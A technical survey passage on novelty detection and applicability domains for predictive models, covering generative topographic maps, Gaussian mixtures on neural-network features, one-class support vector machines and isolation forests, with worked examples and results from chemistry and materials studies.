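Tying the components of a mixture together makes it practical to use many of them. *Developments of the Generative Topographic Mapping*, by Bishop, Svensén and Williams, describes extensions of the generative topographic map (GTM), which they introduced in 1998 as a probabilistic version of the self-organising map, an older method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The GTM is a flat grid of nodes, bent through feature space like a rubber sheet so that it passes close to the training points. Each node is the centre of a round Gaussian, and all the Gaussians have the same width and weight.

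A node at position *u* on the flat map has its centre in feature space at

*y*(*u*) = Σ *W*ⱼ *φ*ⱼ(*u*)

where the *φ*ⱼ are broad bumps spread over the map and the *W*ⱼ are adjustable vectors. Expectation-maximisation works as before, except that step 2 updates the *W*ⱼ and the common width instead of separate means and covariances. A penalty on large *W*ⱼ keeps the sheet smooth. Gaspar (2015), in *Cartographie de l’espace chimique*, a doctoral thesis from Strasbourg, mapped 308 molecules that bind gadolinium ions with 625 nodes but only 25 bumps. Each descriptor then needs 25 adjustable numbers, where 625 free centres would need 625. Since all nodes share one width, no single node can collapse onto a compound.

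Gaspar defines two applicability domains that use only the training inputs. The likelihood rule rejects a query if its log-likelihood is below a chosen percentile of the training compounds' values. The density rule averages each node's responsibilities over the training set, discards nodes with a low average, and rejects any query that lands near a discarded node.

The density rule can accept a query far from the training data because responsibilities add up to 1 for every query, however distant. In the six-point example, the right-hand component of the two-component mixture has almost all the responsibility for query 14. That component also holds half the training data, so the density rule would accept the query, although the likelihood rule easily rejects it.

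On the gadolinium data, the density rule accepted 83% of test molecules, with a root-mean-square error of 3.70 in the logarithm of the binding constant. Another rule, which discarded regions where the map poorly reproduced the training molecules' measured binding constants, accepted 81% with an error of 3.43. Gaspar did not test the rules systematically, but the result on this one data set suggests that the training inputs alone do not capture everything that makes a prediction unreliable.

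The likelihood rule has somewhat broader support. In *GTM-Based QSAR Models and Their Applicability Domains*, Gaspar, Baskin and colleagues (2015) tested it on five data sets: the stability of calcium, gadolinium and lutetium complexes, solubility in water, and the activity of thrombin inhibitors. The rule significantly improved the models' performance on four of them.

A flat sheet with edges still assumes a shape for the data. *Spherical GTM* points out that this shape may not match the data's geometry, much as an ellipse does not match an arc.

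### Mixtures on learned features

A Gaussian mixture can use features computed by a neural network instead of hand-picked descriptors. In *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022) did this with networks that predict the forces on atoms, which otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Just before its output, such a network represents each atom with 8 or 16 numbers. The researchers fitted a mixture with full covariances to these numbers for the training atoms, using *k*-means to initialize it and BIC to choose the number of components.

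The usual alternative is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starts and treat their disagreement as a warning. Zhu and colleagues trained on 100 structures of one flexible, drug-like molecule at 300 kelvin and tested at up to 1,200 kelvin. The mixture's score correlated modestly with the force errors, about as well as two ten-network ensembles did, and took about a tenth of the computation. None of the methods was very selective. Catching nearly all the high-error atoms with few false alarms required a cut-off near the 30th percentile of the scores, so most structures would have to go back to the slow calculation.

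They also used the score to choose new training data. Starting from 50 structures, they added the 50 with the highest scores. The average force error on three harder test sets was then 17% to 40% lower than after adding 50 at random. But the benefit was not reliable. In another setting, the average error on one of these test sets was 13% lower, but the largest error nearly doubled.

*Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (Tan, Urata and colleagues, 2023) found that the mixture's performance depended on how far the test data lay from the training data. In a test on ten small organic molecules, the training and test structures came from the same simulations. The mixture scored worst of four methods on every measure, although the differences were within the error bars. In a test on ammonia, the training set was 78 structures with energies up to 5 kilocalories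 per mole, and the test structures went up to 100 kilocalories per mole. The mixture and the ensemble beat the other two methods on every measure in this test.

The ammonia result is surprising given how little data the mixture had. The network used 128 features, so each full covariance matrix had 8,256 distinct entries, while 78 structures of a four-atom molecule provide at most 312 feature vectors. The test structures were probably so far from the training data that even a poor density estimate could rank them. Overall, Tan and colleagues concluded that single-network methods could not consistently match ensembles.

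A Gaussian mixture's negative log-likelihood can rank predictions well without giving the size of their errors. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) warns that it need not scale with the prediction error and typically needs recalibrating before it is used as an error estimate. It can still guide a search because it changes smoothly as atoms move. *Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables* (2024) uses it to steer simulations towards unfamiliar structures.

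More recent work casts doubt on the choice of features. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, use a simpler method related to the Gaussian mixture. They cluster the training atoms of each chemical element, measure a new atom's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, and divide it by a threshold set from that cluster's training distances. They compare features by the rank correlation between the resulting scores and the force error. This correlation is 1 if larger scores always go with larger errors and 0 if there is no relation.

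| Score | Test data from the training source | Test data from a different source |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters on the network's last hidden layer | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Clusters on 131 features from earlier in the network | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Zhu et al. and Tan et al. both took their features from the end of the network, which is the weakest choice for the network considered here. Its last hidden layer depends on only 17 numbers, while the arrangement of seven or more neighbours around an atom can vary in at least 18 independent ways. Different arrangements can therefore produce identical features, and no density estimate based on those features can separate them. Both groups used other networks, so they may have lost less information.

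The correlation peaked at four or eight clusters per element and fell at sixteen. Averaging each atom's score with its neighbours' raised the correlations for the 131 features to 0.50 and 0.62, still well short of the ensemble's. The score's advantage is speed, since it adds between under 1% and about 6% to the time of a simulation, while three networks roughly triple it.

In a screening test on crystals, rejecting every structure with an atom beyond its cluster's threshold cut the average error in formation energy from 17.7 to 16.3 millielectronvolts per atom, but discarded a fifth of the structures. In *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a detector based on Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.513 over 264 tests on materials networks, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

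## One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws the boundary of the trusted region without first estimating a density. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000) justifies this with a principle from Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of SVMs, that one should never solve a more general problem than the one at hand. Sometimes there is no density to estimate. If all the training points lie exactly on a curve in the plane, the density on the curve would be infinite because the curve has no area, but it is still easy to draw a thin region around it.

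Vapnik's group had tried a similar idea more than three decades earlier. Their version allowed only flat boundaries and could not tolerate outliers, and they soon moved on to problems with two classes.

### Separating the data from the origin

The method needs a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), which here measures how alike two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = e^(−‖*x*−*y*‖²/(2*h*²))

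The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its width *h* plays the same role as the bandwidth in a density estimate. Many programs use the parameter γ = 1/(2*h*²) instead, so a large γ means a narrow kernel.

The kernel corresponds to a map *φ* that sends each input to a point in another space, usually one with far more dimensions. In that space, *k*(*x*, *y*) is the dot product of *φ*(*x*) and *φ*(*y*). The method uses only these dot products, so it never has to calculate *φ*. With a Gaussian kernel, every mapped point is at distance 1 from the origin because *k*(*x*, *x*) = 1, and the angle between any two points is less than 90 degrees because *k* is always positive. The mapped training data therefore lie on one side of a sphere around the origin, and a plane can always separate them from the origin.

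The one-class SVM looks for the plane *w*·*φ*(*x*) = *ρ* that is as far from the origin as possible while leaving most of the training points beyond it. In its first form, called the primal problem, the task is to minimise

½‖*w*‖² − *ρ* + (1/(*νn*)) Σ *ξ*ᵢ

subject to *w*·*φ*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *ρ* − *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0 for each of the *n* training points. The slack *ξ*ᵢ is the amount by which point *i* falls short of the plane. The user chooses *ν* (nu), a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price of slack. A small nu makes it expensive to leave a training point outside.

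Software usually solves an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one weight *α*ᵢ for each training point. The task is to minimise

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *α*ᵢ*α*ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ *α*ᵢ ≤ 1/(*νn*) and Σ *α*ᵢ = 1. The double sum adds up the similarity of every pair of training points, so a point with many close neighbours is expensive to weight. The solution moves weight away from the middle of a cluster and towards its edge.

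The score of a query *x* is Σ *α*ᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*), and the user accepts the query if the score is at least *ρ*. Training points with positive weight are the support vectors. Points well inside the boundary have zero weight, and points outside it have the maximum, 1/(*νn*). A point with a weight between these limits lies on the boundary, so its score equals *ρ*.

When trained on the six points 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, with a kernel width of 1 and nu at 0.1, the SVM gives a weight of 1/4 to each of 0, 2, 8 and 10, and zero to 1 and 9. The offset *ρ* is 0.284. The SVM accepts query 1, which scores 0.303, and rejects queries 5 and 14, which score 0.006 and 0.0001, both below *ρ*. The trusted region runs from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10.

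Points with zero weight don't affect the score, so a user can delete them after training. This makes queries faster than with a kernel density estimate, but anyone who shares the region still has to reveal the support vectors, which include the most unusual compounds.

### What nu guarantees

Nu is an upper bound on the fraction of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. Both bounds hold because the weights add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/(*νn*). Every point outside the boundary has this maximum weight, so there can be at most *νn* such points. At least *νn* points must have nonzero weight, which makes them support vectors, for the total to reach 1. Schölkopf and colleagues also proved that both fractions approach nu as the training set grows, provided that no single point has positive probability under the distribution and the kernel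 is a smooth function such as the Gaussian.

With few points, the bounds can be very loose. In one of their two-dimensional examples, with nu at 0.1, only 3% of the points were outside and 24% were support vectors. With a width of 1, the six points give the same region for every nu below two thirds, with no points outside and four support vectors. When nu is 0.8, the region shrinks to just the points 1 and 9.

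Nu is therefore a poor tool for removing a known number of bad points from a small set. Suppose the training set has a seventh, stray point at 5. A kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 1 gives it the lowest density of the seven. If a user sets nu to 1/7 to exclude this one point, the SVM puts it exactly on the boundary, so the region still includes it. The same happens at every nu up to about 0.65. The stray point resembles no other training point, so giving it a large weight adds little to the objective that the SVM minimizes. In a set of 1,000 points with nu at 0.05, no weight can exceed 0.02, and a lone stray point usually falls outside the region unless the kernel is very narrow.

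Two widely used programs, LibSVM and scikit-learn, set nu to 0.5 by default. This lets the boundary exclude up to half of the training data, which is rarely desirable for a trusted region.

### Enclosing the data in a ball

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, proposed a method that later became known as support vector data description (SVDD). Instead of a plane, it looks for the smallest ball that contains most of the training points. The task is to minimise

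*R*² + *C* Σ *ξ*ᵢ

subject to ‖*φ*(*x*ᵢ) − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² + *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0, where *a* is the centre of the ball, *R* is its radius and *C* is the price of leaving points outside. Without a kernel, the ball lies in the original feature space. For the six points it is the interval from 0 to 10, so it accepts query 5 just as the range check does. A Gaussian kernel lets the region follow the data.

The dual problem for the ball is to maximise

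Σᵢ *α*ᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ *α*ᵢ*α*ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

with weights between 0 and *C* that add up to 1. If *k*(*x*, *x*) is the same for every input, the first sum is a constant and can be ignored. What remains is the dual of the one-class SVM with *C* = 1/(*νn*), so the two methods give the same boundary. In geometric terms, the mapped points all lie on a sphere, and a ball and a plane can cut the same cap from a sphere.

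This holds for the Gaussian kernel and for any kernel scaled so that each input has a similarity of 1 with itself. With other kernels, the two methods can differ greatly. With the ordinary dot product, for example, SVDD still gives a closed ball, but the one-class SVM divides feature space in two with a hyperplane and accepts any query on the data's side, however far away.

### From boundary to density estimate

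When nu is 1, no weight can exceed 1/*n*, so all *n* weights must equal 1/*n* to add up to 1. The score is then the average of the kernel over the training points, which is a kernel density estimate apart from a constant factor. For the six points with a width of 1, query 1 scores 0.369. Multiplying by 0.399, the peak height of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, gives the density of 0.147 found earlier for the same bandwidth.

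At nu = 1, any *ρ* at or above the highest training score solves the problem, so the SVM provides a score but no usable cut-off. The user has to choose one, as with any density estimate.

As nu decreases, the weights become less equal and the ranking of queries can change. The table shows the scores for the six points with a kernel width of 4, which was wide enough to make the density estimate peak in the empty gap.

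| Point | Score with nu = 0.1 | Score with nu = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training point 0 | 0.521 | 0.518 |
| Query 1 | 0.530 | 0.562 |
| Training point 2 | 0.521 | 0.588 |
| Query 5 | 0.481 | 0.606 |
| Query 14 | 0.294 | 0.235 |

Query 5 has the highest score in the table when nu is 1, but when nu is 0.1 it scores below all the training points and the SVM rejects it. The outermost points, 0 and 10, now have 92% of the weight together. The points at 2 and 8, whose bumps filled the gap in the density estimate, have 4% each.

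On these points, the SVM rejects query 5 at any kernel width up to about 4.5. A density estimate that accepts all six training points starts to accept query 5 at a bandwidth of about 3.3. The SVM can therefore use a slightly wider kernel and still reject query 5, but this example favors the SVM because the groups are tidy and have no outliers.

### Kernel width

A kernel that is too narrow shrinks the region to almost no length. With a width of 0.3 and a low nu, all six training points are support vectors and lie on the boundary, and the SVM rejects even a query at 1.5, halfway between two of them. A density estimate with a narrow bandwidth still keeps a small interval around each point if the user sets the cut-off low enough.

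With a width of 5, the only support vectors are 0 and 10, and the region is the whole interval between them. As the width grows further, the boundary approaches the plain ball of SVDD.

Raising nu also shrinks the region, but it does so by leaving out sparse areas, even when the boundary is smooth, whereas narrowing the kernel makes the boundary follow small details of the data. Schölkopf and colleagues show both effects on a cloud of data with a few additional points in one corner. At nu = 0.5, those points barely influenced the boundary. Lowering nu to 0.1 increased their influence, as did narrowing the kernel with nu still at 0.5. The researchers left the choice of kernel width as an open problem.

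### Tuning without outliers

The usual way to tune a classifier is to try several settings and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on held-out data. This doesn't work when the held-out data contain only legitimate inputs, because a region that accepts everything would make no errors.

The number of support vectors has the same weakness. Divided by *n*, it estimates how often the SVM will reject a legitimate query, because a support vector may fall outside the boundary when the SVM is retrained without it, while removing any other point changes nothing. For the six points, the estimate is 4/6 at a width of 1 and 2/6 at a width of 5. Choosing the width with the lower estimate therefore selects the wider kernel, which accepts query 5.

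Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, point out that a user who is willing to reject, say, 5% of legitimate inputs has fixed only one of the two settings. Many combinations of width and nu reach 5%, with quite different regions. To choose between them, they generate artificial outliers spread evenly through a ball around the training data. The share of these outliers that the SVM accepts estimates the volume of the region. They then pick the width and nu that minimise

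*λ* × (fraction of support vectors) + (1 − *λ*) × (fraction of artificial outliers accepted)

with *λ* = ½ in their experiments. On a banana-shaped set of points in two dimensions, with 1,000 artificial outliers, the resulting boundary followed the banana but left out some of the legitimate points.

The criterion needs a reasonable number of training points. On the six points, it equals 0.53 for the sensible region at a width of 1 and 0.50 for the collapsed region at a width of 0.3. Lower is better, so it selects the collapsed region, which rejects practically everything. With a few hundred points from the same two stretches, the fraction of support vectors at a width of 1 would be small, and the sensible region would score much better. The method also needs more artificial outliers when there are more features. For handwritten digits compressed to about 30 features, Tax and Duin generated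 100,000 artificial outliers to train on a class with 400 examples.

A rule that takes less computation is to start with a narrow kernel and widen it until the number of support vectors stops falling much. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues use this rule in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020), but note that choosing the width automatically is difficult. The rule works well on the six points because the number of support vectors stays at four for widths from about 0.9 to about 4.2, and any width from 1 to the top of that range gives the right region. With real data, the number may not level off so clearly.

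Lenz, Peralta and Cornelis (2021), in *Optimised one-class classification performance*, measured how well one-class methods perform when outliers are available for tuning. They made 246 one-class problems from 50 public data sets by treating one class as legitimate and all the others as outliers. They tuned five methods, trying up to 50 settings for each, and measured the AUROC on separate test data. The five were the one-class support vector machine and four methods that score a query by its distances to nearby training points.

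Tuning helped the SVM more than most of the other methods. With its first settings it scored well below three of them, but it overtook them during tuning. It took 37 trials to come within 0.001 of its final average AUROC, while the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour took 5. After 50 trials, the SVM and average localised proximity were significantly better than the other three methods. Average localised proximity compares a query's distances to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours. Its score did not differ significantly from the SVM's, but the SVM was much slower to tune because each trial required training new models.

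The SVM did relatively better on the harder problems. On problems where at least one of the two methods reached an AUROC of 0.8, average localised proximity did better 46% of the time and the SVM 41%. Choosing whichever method did better on the tuning data worked better than always using the same one, and it picked the worse method for the test data in only 21% of cases.

These results probably overstate how much tuning would help in drawing a trusted region. The outliers used for tuning came from the same classes as those in the test, and someone drawing a trusted region rarely has such examples. Lenz and colleagues acknowledge that outliers available for tuning may be unrepresentative, and that one-class problems from sources other than ordinary classification data would be useful. Even in this test, tuning did not always help, especially on small data sets. The test also concerned class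 membership and involved no predictor, so it did not measure prediction errors.

### Early use in chemistry

In 2010, Baskin, Kireeva and Varnek used a one-class SVM to define the applicability domain of QSAR models. They treated the domain as a density level set, arguing that models predict better there, and used the SVM to find its boundary. The method works with very large numbers of descriptors and with kernels that compare molecules directly as graphs of atoms and bonds. They reported that it improved the performance of models that predict how strongly organic molecules bind alkaline-earth metals, such as calcium, in water.

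In the same year, Fechner, Jahn and colleagues published *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models*, a study of virtual screening, in which a model ranks a large library of molecules so that chemists can test the most promising ones. The study was motivated by graph kernels. Its predictors used them to compare molecules and had no descriptors for the molecule as a whole, so they could not use a box or a convex hull in descriptor space.

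One study compared three scores for a model's applicability domain. The first was the average kernel similarity of a query to the training compounds, which is a kernel density estimate without an adjustable bandwidth. The second was a weighted version that used the predictor's support vectors and their weights. The third was a one-class SVM with LibSVM's default setting.

The libraries mixed known active molecules for three proteins with many more decoys, which are molecules presumed to be inactive. In this study, AUROC measures how well the predictor ranks active molecules above decoys, not the quality of the domain score. The table shows how AUROC changed as the one-class SVM removed more molecules, with the number of active molecules left in brackets. The optimal assignment kernel finds the best pairing between the atoms of two molecules, and the marginalised graph kernel compares chains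 of atoms.

| Compounds kept | Thrombin, optimal assignment | Factor Xa, optimal assignment | Factor Xa, marginalised graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 (24) | 0.74 (64) | 0.54 (64) |
| About half | 0.88 (11) | 0.78 (58) | 0.56 (55) |
| 200 | 0.94 (9) | 0.73 (56) | 0.41 (14) |
| 100 | 0.97 (8) | 0.61 (45) | 0.47 (8) |

For thrombin, the predictor did slightly worse than guessing without a filter (AUROC 0.45), but it ranked the 100 most familiar of the 1,172 compounds almost perfectly. Only 8 of the 24 active molecules were among those 100, so the second result is based on very few actives, and a chemist who tested only those compounds would miss two thirds of the actives. Fechner and colleagues reply that the predictor would have ranked the excluded actives badly anyway, which is fair given its poor performance without the filter.

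For factor Xa, the predictor with the marginalised graph kernel was not useful on the library at any level of filtering. With the optimal assignment kernel, mild filtering improved the ranking slightly, but strict filtering made it worse.

When the SVM kept 100 of the 2,156 compounds in the factor Xa screen, 45 of them were active, while a random 100 would contain about 3. The training set consisted of molecules that chemists had tested against factor Xa, so resemblance to it was already a good sign of activity. The domain score therefore did much of the screening, but AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the compounds kept.

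All three scores gave nearly the same results. For thrombin with the optimal assignment kernel, each reached 0.97 with 8 actives left. This was to be expected because the default nu of 0.5 limits each weight to 2/*n*, twice the equal weight in a density estimate, which keeps the SVM's score close to the plain average. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how a one-class SVM with a low nu would perform. The density scores were also faster because they used kernel values that the predictor had already calculated, whereas the SVM roughly doubled the time for each prediction.

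Fechner and colleagues ranked the compounds by score and cut the list at a chosen length, so they also did not test the boundary that the SVM had drawn. For thrombin, keeping 100 compounds put the cut-off at −7.1, whereas the boundary is at 0 and the lowest training compound scored −6.5. They found no default cut-off that suited every kernel and protein, and suggested discarding the lower half of the library as a rule of thumb.

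### Boundaries as constraints in optimisation

Engineers often use a predictor to search for the best design, such as the operating conditions with the lowest predicted cost. If the predictor badly underestimates the cost in some part of feature space, the search will choose inputs from that part. Restricting the search to a trusted region can prevent this, but the region must exclude nearly all such inputs, because a search can find a small area of error that random queries would rarely hit.

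Schweidtmann and colleagues add the one-class SVM's decision rule to the search as a constraint: Σ *α*ᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) ≥ *ρ*. To test it, they trained small neural networks to imitate a known function with several hills and valleys, using eight two-dimensional training sets of different shapes. They then searched for the input with the lowest predicted value, once within the convex hull of the training points and once within the SVM's boundary, with nu set to 0.03. Because they knew the true function, they could calculate the network's error at each solution.

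| Shape of the training data | Error with convex hull | Error with one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the banana-shaped set, the search with the convex hull ended in the hollow of the curve, which contained no training points. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value was about 3.3. The SVM avoided large errors on all eight sets, although the convex hull did about as well on three of them.

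The SVM was too conservative on the second box, where it excluded a better design at which the network was accurate. The convex hull's solution had a predicted value of −4.2, compared with −3.8 for the SVM's, and both solutions had an error of only 0.05.

Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend the SVM only when the training data have holes or separate clusters. To detect these, they grow balls around the points, as Hyndman and colleagues do, but also record when the balls enclose a gap. Otherwise they use the convex hull, which is simpler and faster. But the banana and the first box have neither holes nor separate clusters, so following this advice would mean using the convex hull for both, with errors of 8.52 and 2.14. The researchers acknowledge that their check can't show that a convex hull is good enough. It seems safer to use the SVM by default unless it makes the search too slow.

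The optimization problem can usually be solved. The researchers used a solver guaranteed to find the best solution within a set tolerance. Such solvers slow down sharply as the number of variables grows, and a standard formulation adds two variables for every support vector. The researchers' version searches over the design variables alone, which made the solver at least 580 times faster. It solved each of the eight problems in under a second.

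They also applied the method to an Italian plant that recovers sulphur from refinery gases. Two neural networks with 20 inputs, trained on about 9,000 measurements, predicted the concentrations of two sulphur compounds in the waste gas. The solver took 0.33 seconds to find an air flow at which the predicted concentrations were in the right proportion. The researchers had no physical model of the plant, so they could not check whether that air flow would have worked.

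## Isolation forests

An isolation forest scores a query by how few random cuts separate it from the training points. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008) to find anomalies in large data sets. Most earlier methods first described the normal data and then looked for points that did not fit. Liu and colleagues skipped the first step, reasoning that anomalies are few and different from normal points, so random cuts should isolate them quickly.

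### The algorithm

1. Draw a random subsample of the training points, usually 256.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a cut at random between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the subsample.
3. Put the points below the cut in one group and the rest in another.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each group, using that group's own lowest and highest values, until every point stands alone or the tree reaches a height limit (8 levels for 256 points).
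5. Build about 100 trees in this way, each from a new subsample.

To score a query, the software passes it down each tree, comparing it with one cut at a time until it reaches a leaf, a group that the tree does not split further. The number of cuts along the way is the path length *h*(*x*). If the height limit left several points in the leaf, the software adds an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate them. The score is

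*s*(*x*) = 2^(−E[*h*(*x*)]/*c*(*n*)), with *c*(*n*) = 2*H*(*n* − 1) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

E[*h*(*x*)] is the average path length over the trees, *n* is the size of the subsample, and *H*(*i*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i*. *c*(*n*) is the average number of steps in a failed search of a binary search tree, which stores *n* items by repeated two-way splits, much as an isolation tree does. For 6 points *c* is 2.9, and for 256 it is about 10.2. An average path length of *c*(*n*) gives a score of 0.5, and shorter paths give scores closer to 1, which indicate stranger points.

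Outliers have short paths because a random cut is more likely to land in a wide empty stretch than in a narrow one. Suppose we add a seventh point at 30 to the six training points 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. Two thirds of first cuts fall between 10 and 30 and isolate the new point. Its expected path length is 1.38, while each of the other six has an expected path length above 3. Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce a two-dimensional example from the original paper, in which it takes 4 cuts to isolate an outlier and 12 to isolate a normal point.

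### Subsampling, speed and scale

An isolation forest often works better on small subsamples, whereas most methods improve with more data. Wikipedia's *Isolation forest* describes two problems that subsampling reduces, swamping and masking. In swamping, normal points lie so close to an anomaly that separating it takes many cuts. In masking, anomalies form a clump, which makes each one harder to isolate. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* that, for data with one feature, the gap needed to detect a whole clump grows with the square of the number of points in it. If 40 of 10,000 training points form such a clump, a subsample of 256 contains about one of them on average, and a single point is easy to isolate.

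This can be a drawback when defining a trusted region, because the 40 points might be a family of compounds on which the predictor works well, and subsampling makes them look like outliers.

Subsampling also makes the method fast. With the usual settings, a query needs at most 8 comparisons in each of 100 trees, or 800 in all, however large the training set is. The trees store only cuts and the number of points in each leaf, so people can share them without revealing the training compounds, as they can with a Gaussian mixture.

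The method doesn't calculate distances, and its features don't need a common scale. Each cut uses one feature, and multiplying that feature by 1,000 moves the cuts along with the points. A chemist can therefore use molecular weight in daltons alongside the number of rings. Taking the logarithm of a feature does change the trees, because it changes the relative spacing of its values.

An isolation forest picks features at random, so it is as likely to cut on an irrelevant feature as on any other, and each such cut uses up one of a tree's eight levels. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose authors include Ting, nevertheless lists robustness to irrelevant features among the method's strengths.

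### The gap in the six-point example

Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the expected path length with one feature and fully grown trees. For a training point *x*ᵢ, with the *n* points in increasing order, it is

Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ⱼ₋₁)/(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ₋₁) + Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ⱼ₋₁)/(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

The first sum covers the gaps to the left of *x*ᵢ and the second covers those to the right. Each term is the chance that a cut lands in its gap before one lands between that gap and *x*ᵢ. For the training point at 10, the terms are 0.10, 0.11, 0.75, 0.50 and 1, which add to 2.46.

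Zheng and colleagues proved that the expected path length for a query between two training points lies on a straight line between the values at those points. Query 5 is between 2 and 8, which both have an expected path length of 2.77, so it also gets 2.77. The table gives the results when every tree uses all six points.

| Point | Expected path length | Score (higher is stranger) |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1, and training points 1 and 9 | 3.09 | 0.48 |
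| Training points 2 and 8 | 2.77 | 0.52 |
| Query 5 | 2.77 | 0.52 |
| Training points 0 and 10 | 2.46 | 0.56 |
| Query 14 | 2.46 | 0.56 |

The forest ranks query 5, in the middle of the empty gap, as more normal than two of the training points. A point at the end of the data needs cuts on only one side to isolate it, while 2 and 8 need cuts on both. Query 5 always lands in the leaf of either 2 or 8, depending on whether the cut in the gap falls above or below 5. A cut-off strict enough to reject query 5 would also reject four of the six training points.

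A wider gap would not help, because the expected path length stays above 2.5 in the gap and below 2.5 at the two ends no matter how far apart the two groups are.

An isolation forest can miss even a stray training point in the gap. With a seventh training point at 5, the expected path length is 2.90 there and 2.69 at 0 and 10, so the forest ranks the two end points as more anomalous. The stray point ranks as the most anomalous only when the gap on each side of it reaches about 4, or four times the spacing within the groups. With 50 points in each group instead of three, the gap must be about 11. This fits a result by Zheng and colleagues that the gap needed to detect a central anomaly grows with the square root of the number of normal points. The distance to the nearest neighbour picks out the stray point as soon as the gap exceeds the spacing. However, Zheng and colleagues note that a forest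 does not require choosing a number of neighbours, and a bad choice can make a distance method miss anomalies too.

### Queries beyond the training data

The query at 14 gets the same score as the training point at 10, and so would a query at 1,000. Every cut lies between the lowest and highest training values, so all three points fall on the same side of every cut and reach the same leaf. *Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) describes the leaves of a tree as a partition of the whole feature space. The outermost leaves therefore extend to infinity, and the score is constant within each leaf.

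With one feature, every query's expected path is at least as long as some training point's. A cut-off that accepts all the training points therefore accepts every query, so the forest does worse here than a simple range check, which at least rejects 14.

With several features, the forest treats any out-of-range value as if it were the nearest training extreme. It can still reject a query that is extreme in many features at once, because that combination may be rarer than anything in the training set. But a molecule with one value far outside the training range, and ordinary values otherwise, gets the same score as if that value were at the edge of the range.

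Outlying training points make the forest reject more queries, but only on their own side of the data. Suppose the training set again includes the stray point at 30, and the user sets the cut-off to reject it while accepting the other six. The forest then rejects queries above about 13.2, including the query at 14. A query at −1,000, on the other side, still gets the same score as the training point at 0, so the forest accepts it.

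Wikipedia states that isolation forests perform well even when the training set contains no anomalies. The six-point example is a reason not to rely on this for a trusted region. The method was designed to find odd points within a data set, where every point it scores lies within the range of the data, but a trusted region must handle queries from outside that range.

The out-of-range result holds for any forest that cuts one feature at a time within the range of the training data and scores by path length alone. This includes the original algorithm and scikit-learn's version. MathWorks describes a MATLAB version that grows every tree until each point has its own leaf, and the figures in the table use the same setting. Limiting the trees' height changes those figures slightly but doesn't affect the out-of-range result.

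Some software can work around the problem by penalising out-of-range values. Cortes (2024) documents this option in *Package ‘isotree’* and suggests trying it on small data sets, although it is off by default. Users of other software can add a separate range check, which would reject query 14 but still accept query 5.

A variant called iNNE handles both queries. As Cao and colleagues explain, it replaces the cuts with balls. Each ball is centred on a point of the subsample and reaches to that point's nearest neighbour. A query outside all the balls gets the highest score, 1. If the subsample is all six points, every ball has radius 1, so queries 5 and 14 both score 1 while the training points score 0. But iNNE measures distances, so its features again need a common scale.

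### False bands and slanted cuts

Cuts parallel to the axes cause another error when there are two or more features. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, trained a forest on a round, bell-shaped cluster centred on the origin and mapped its scores. The scores should have depended only on distance from the centre, but the map had bands of falsely low scores extending along both axes. A query at (4, 0) is about as far out as one at (3, 3), but its second feature has the most typical value possible, so it takes many cuts on that feature to isolate it.

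With clusters at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands cross and form two "ghost" clusters, near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there are no data. Suppose the first cut separates the clusters at 5 on the first feature. A query at (0, 0) then falls on the same side as the cluster at (0, 10). Its second value is far below that cluster's range, so the forest scores it like the cluster's lowest member. In chemistry, the same error could affect a heavy molecule with many polar groups if the training set contained only light molecules with many such groups and heavy ones with few.

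Hariri and colleagues removed the bands and ghost clusters from their maps by slanting the cuts. At each step, their extended isolation forest draws a random direction *v* and a random point *p* within the range of the group, and sends a query *x* to the left if (*x* − *p*)·*v* ≤ 0. The extended forest also gave higher scores to the space between the two clusters, which the standard forest did not do.

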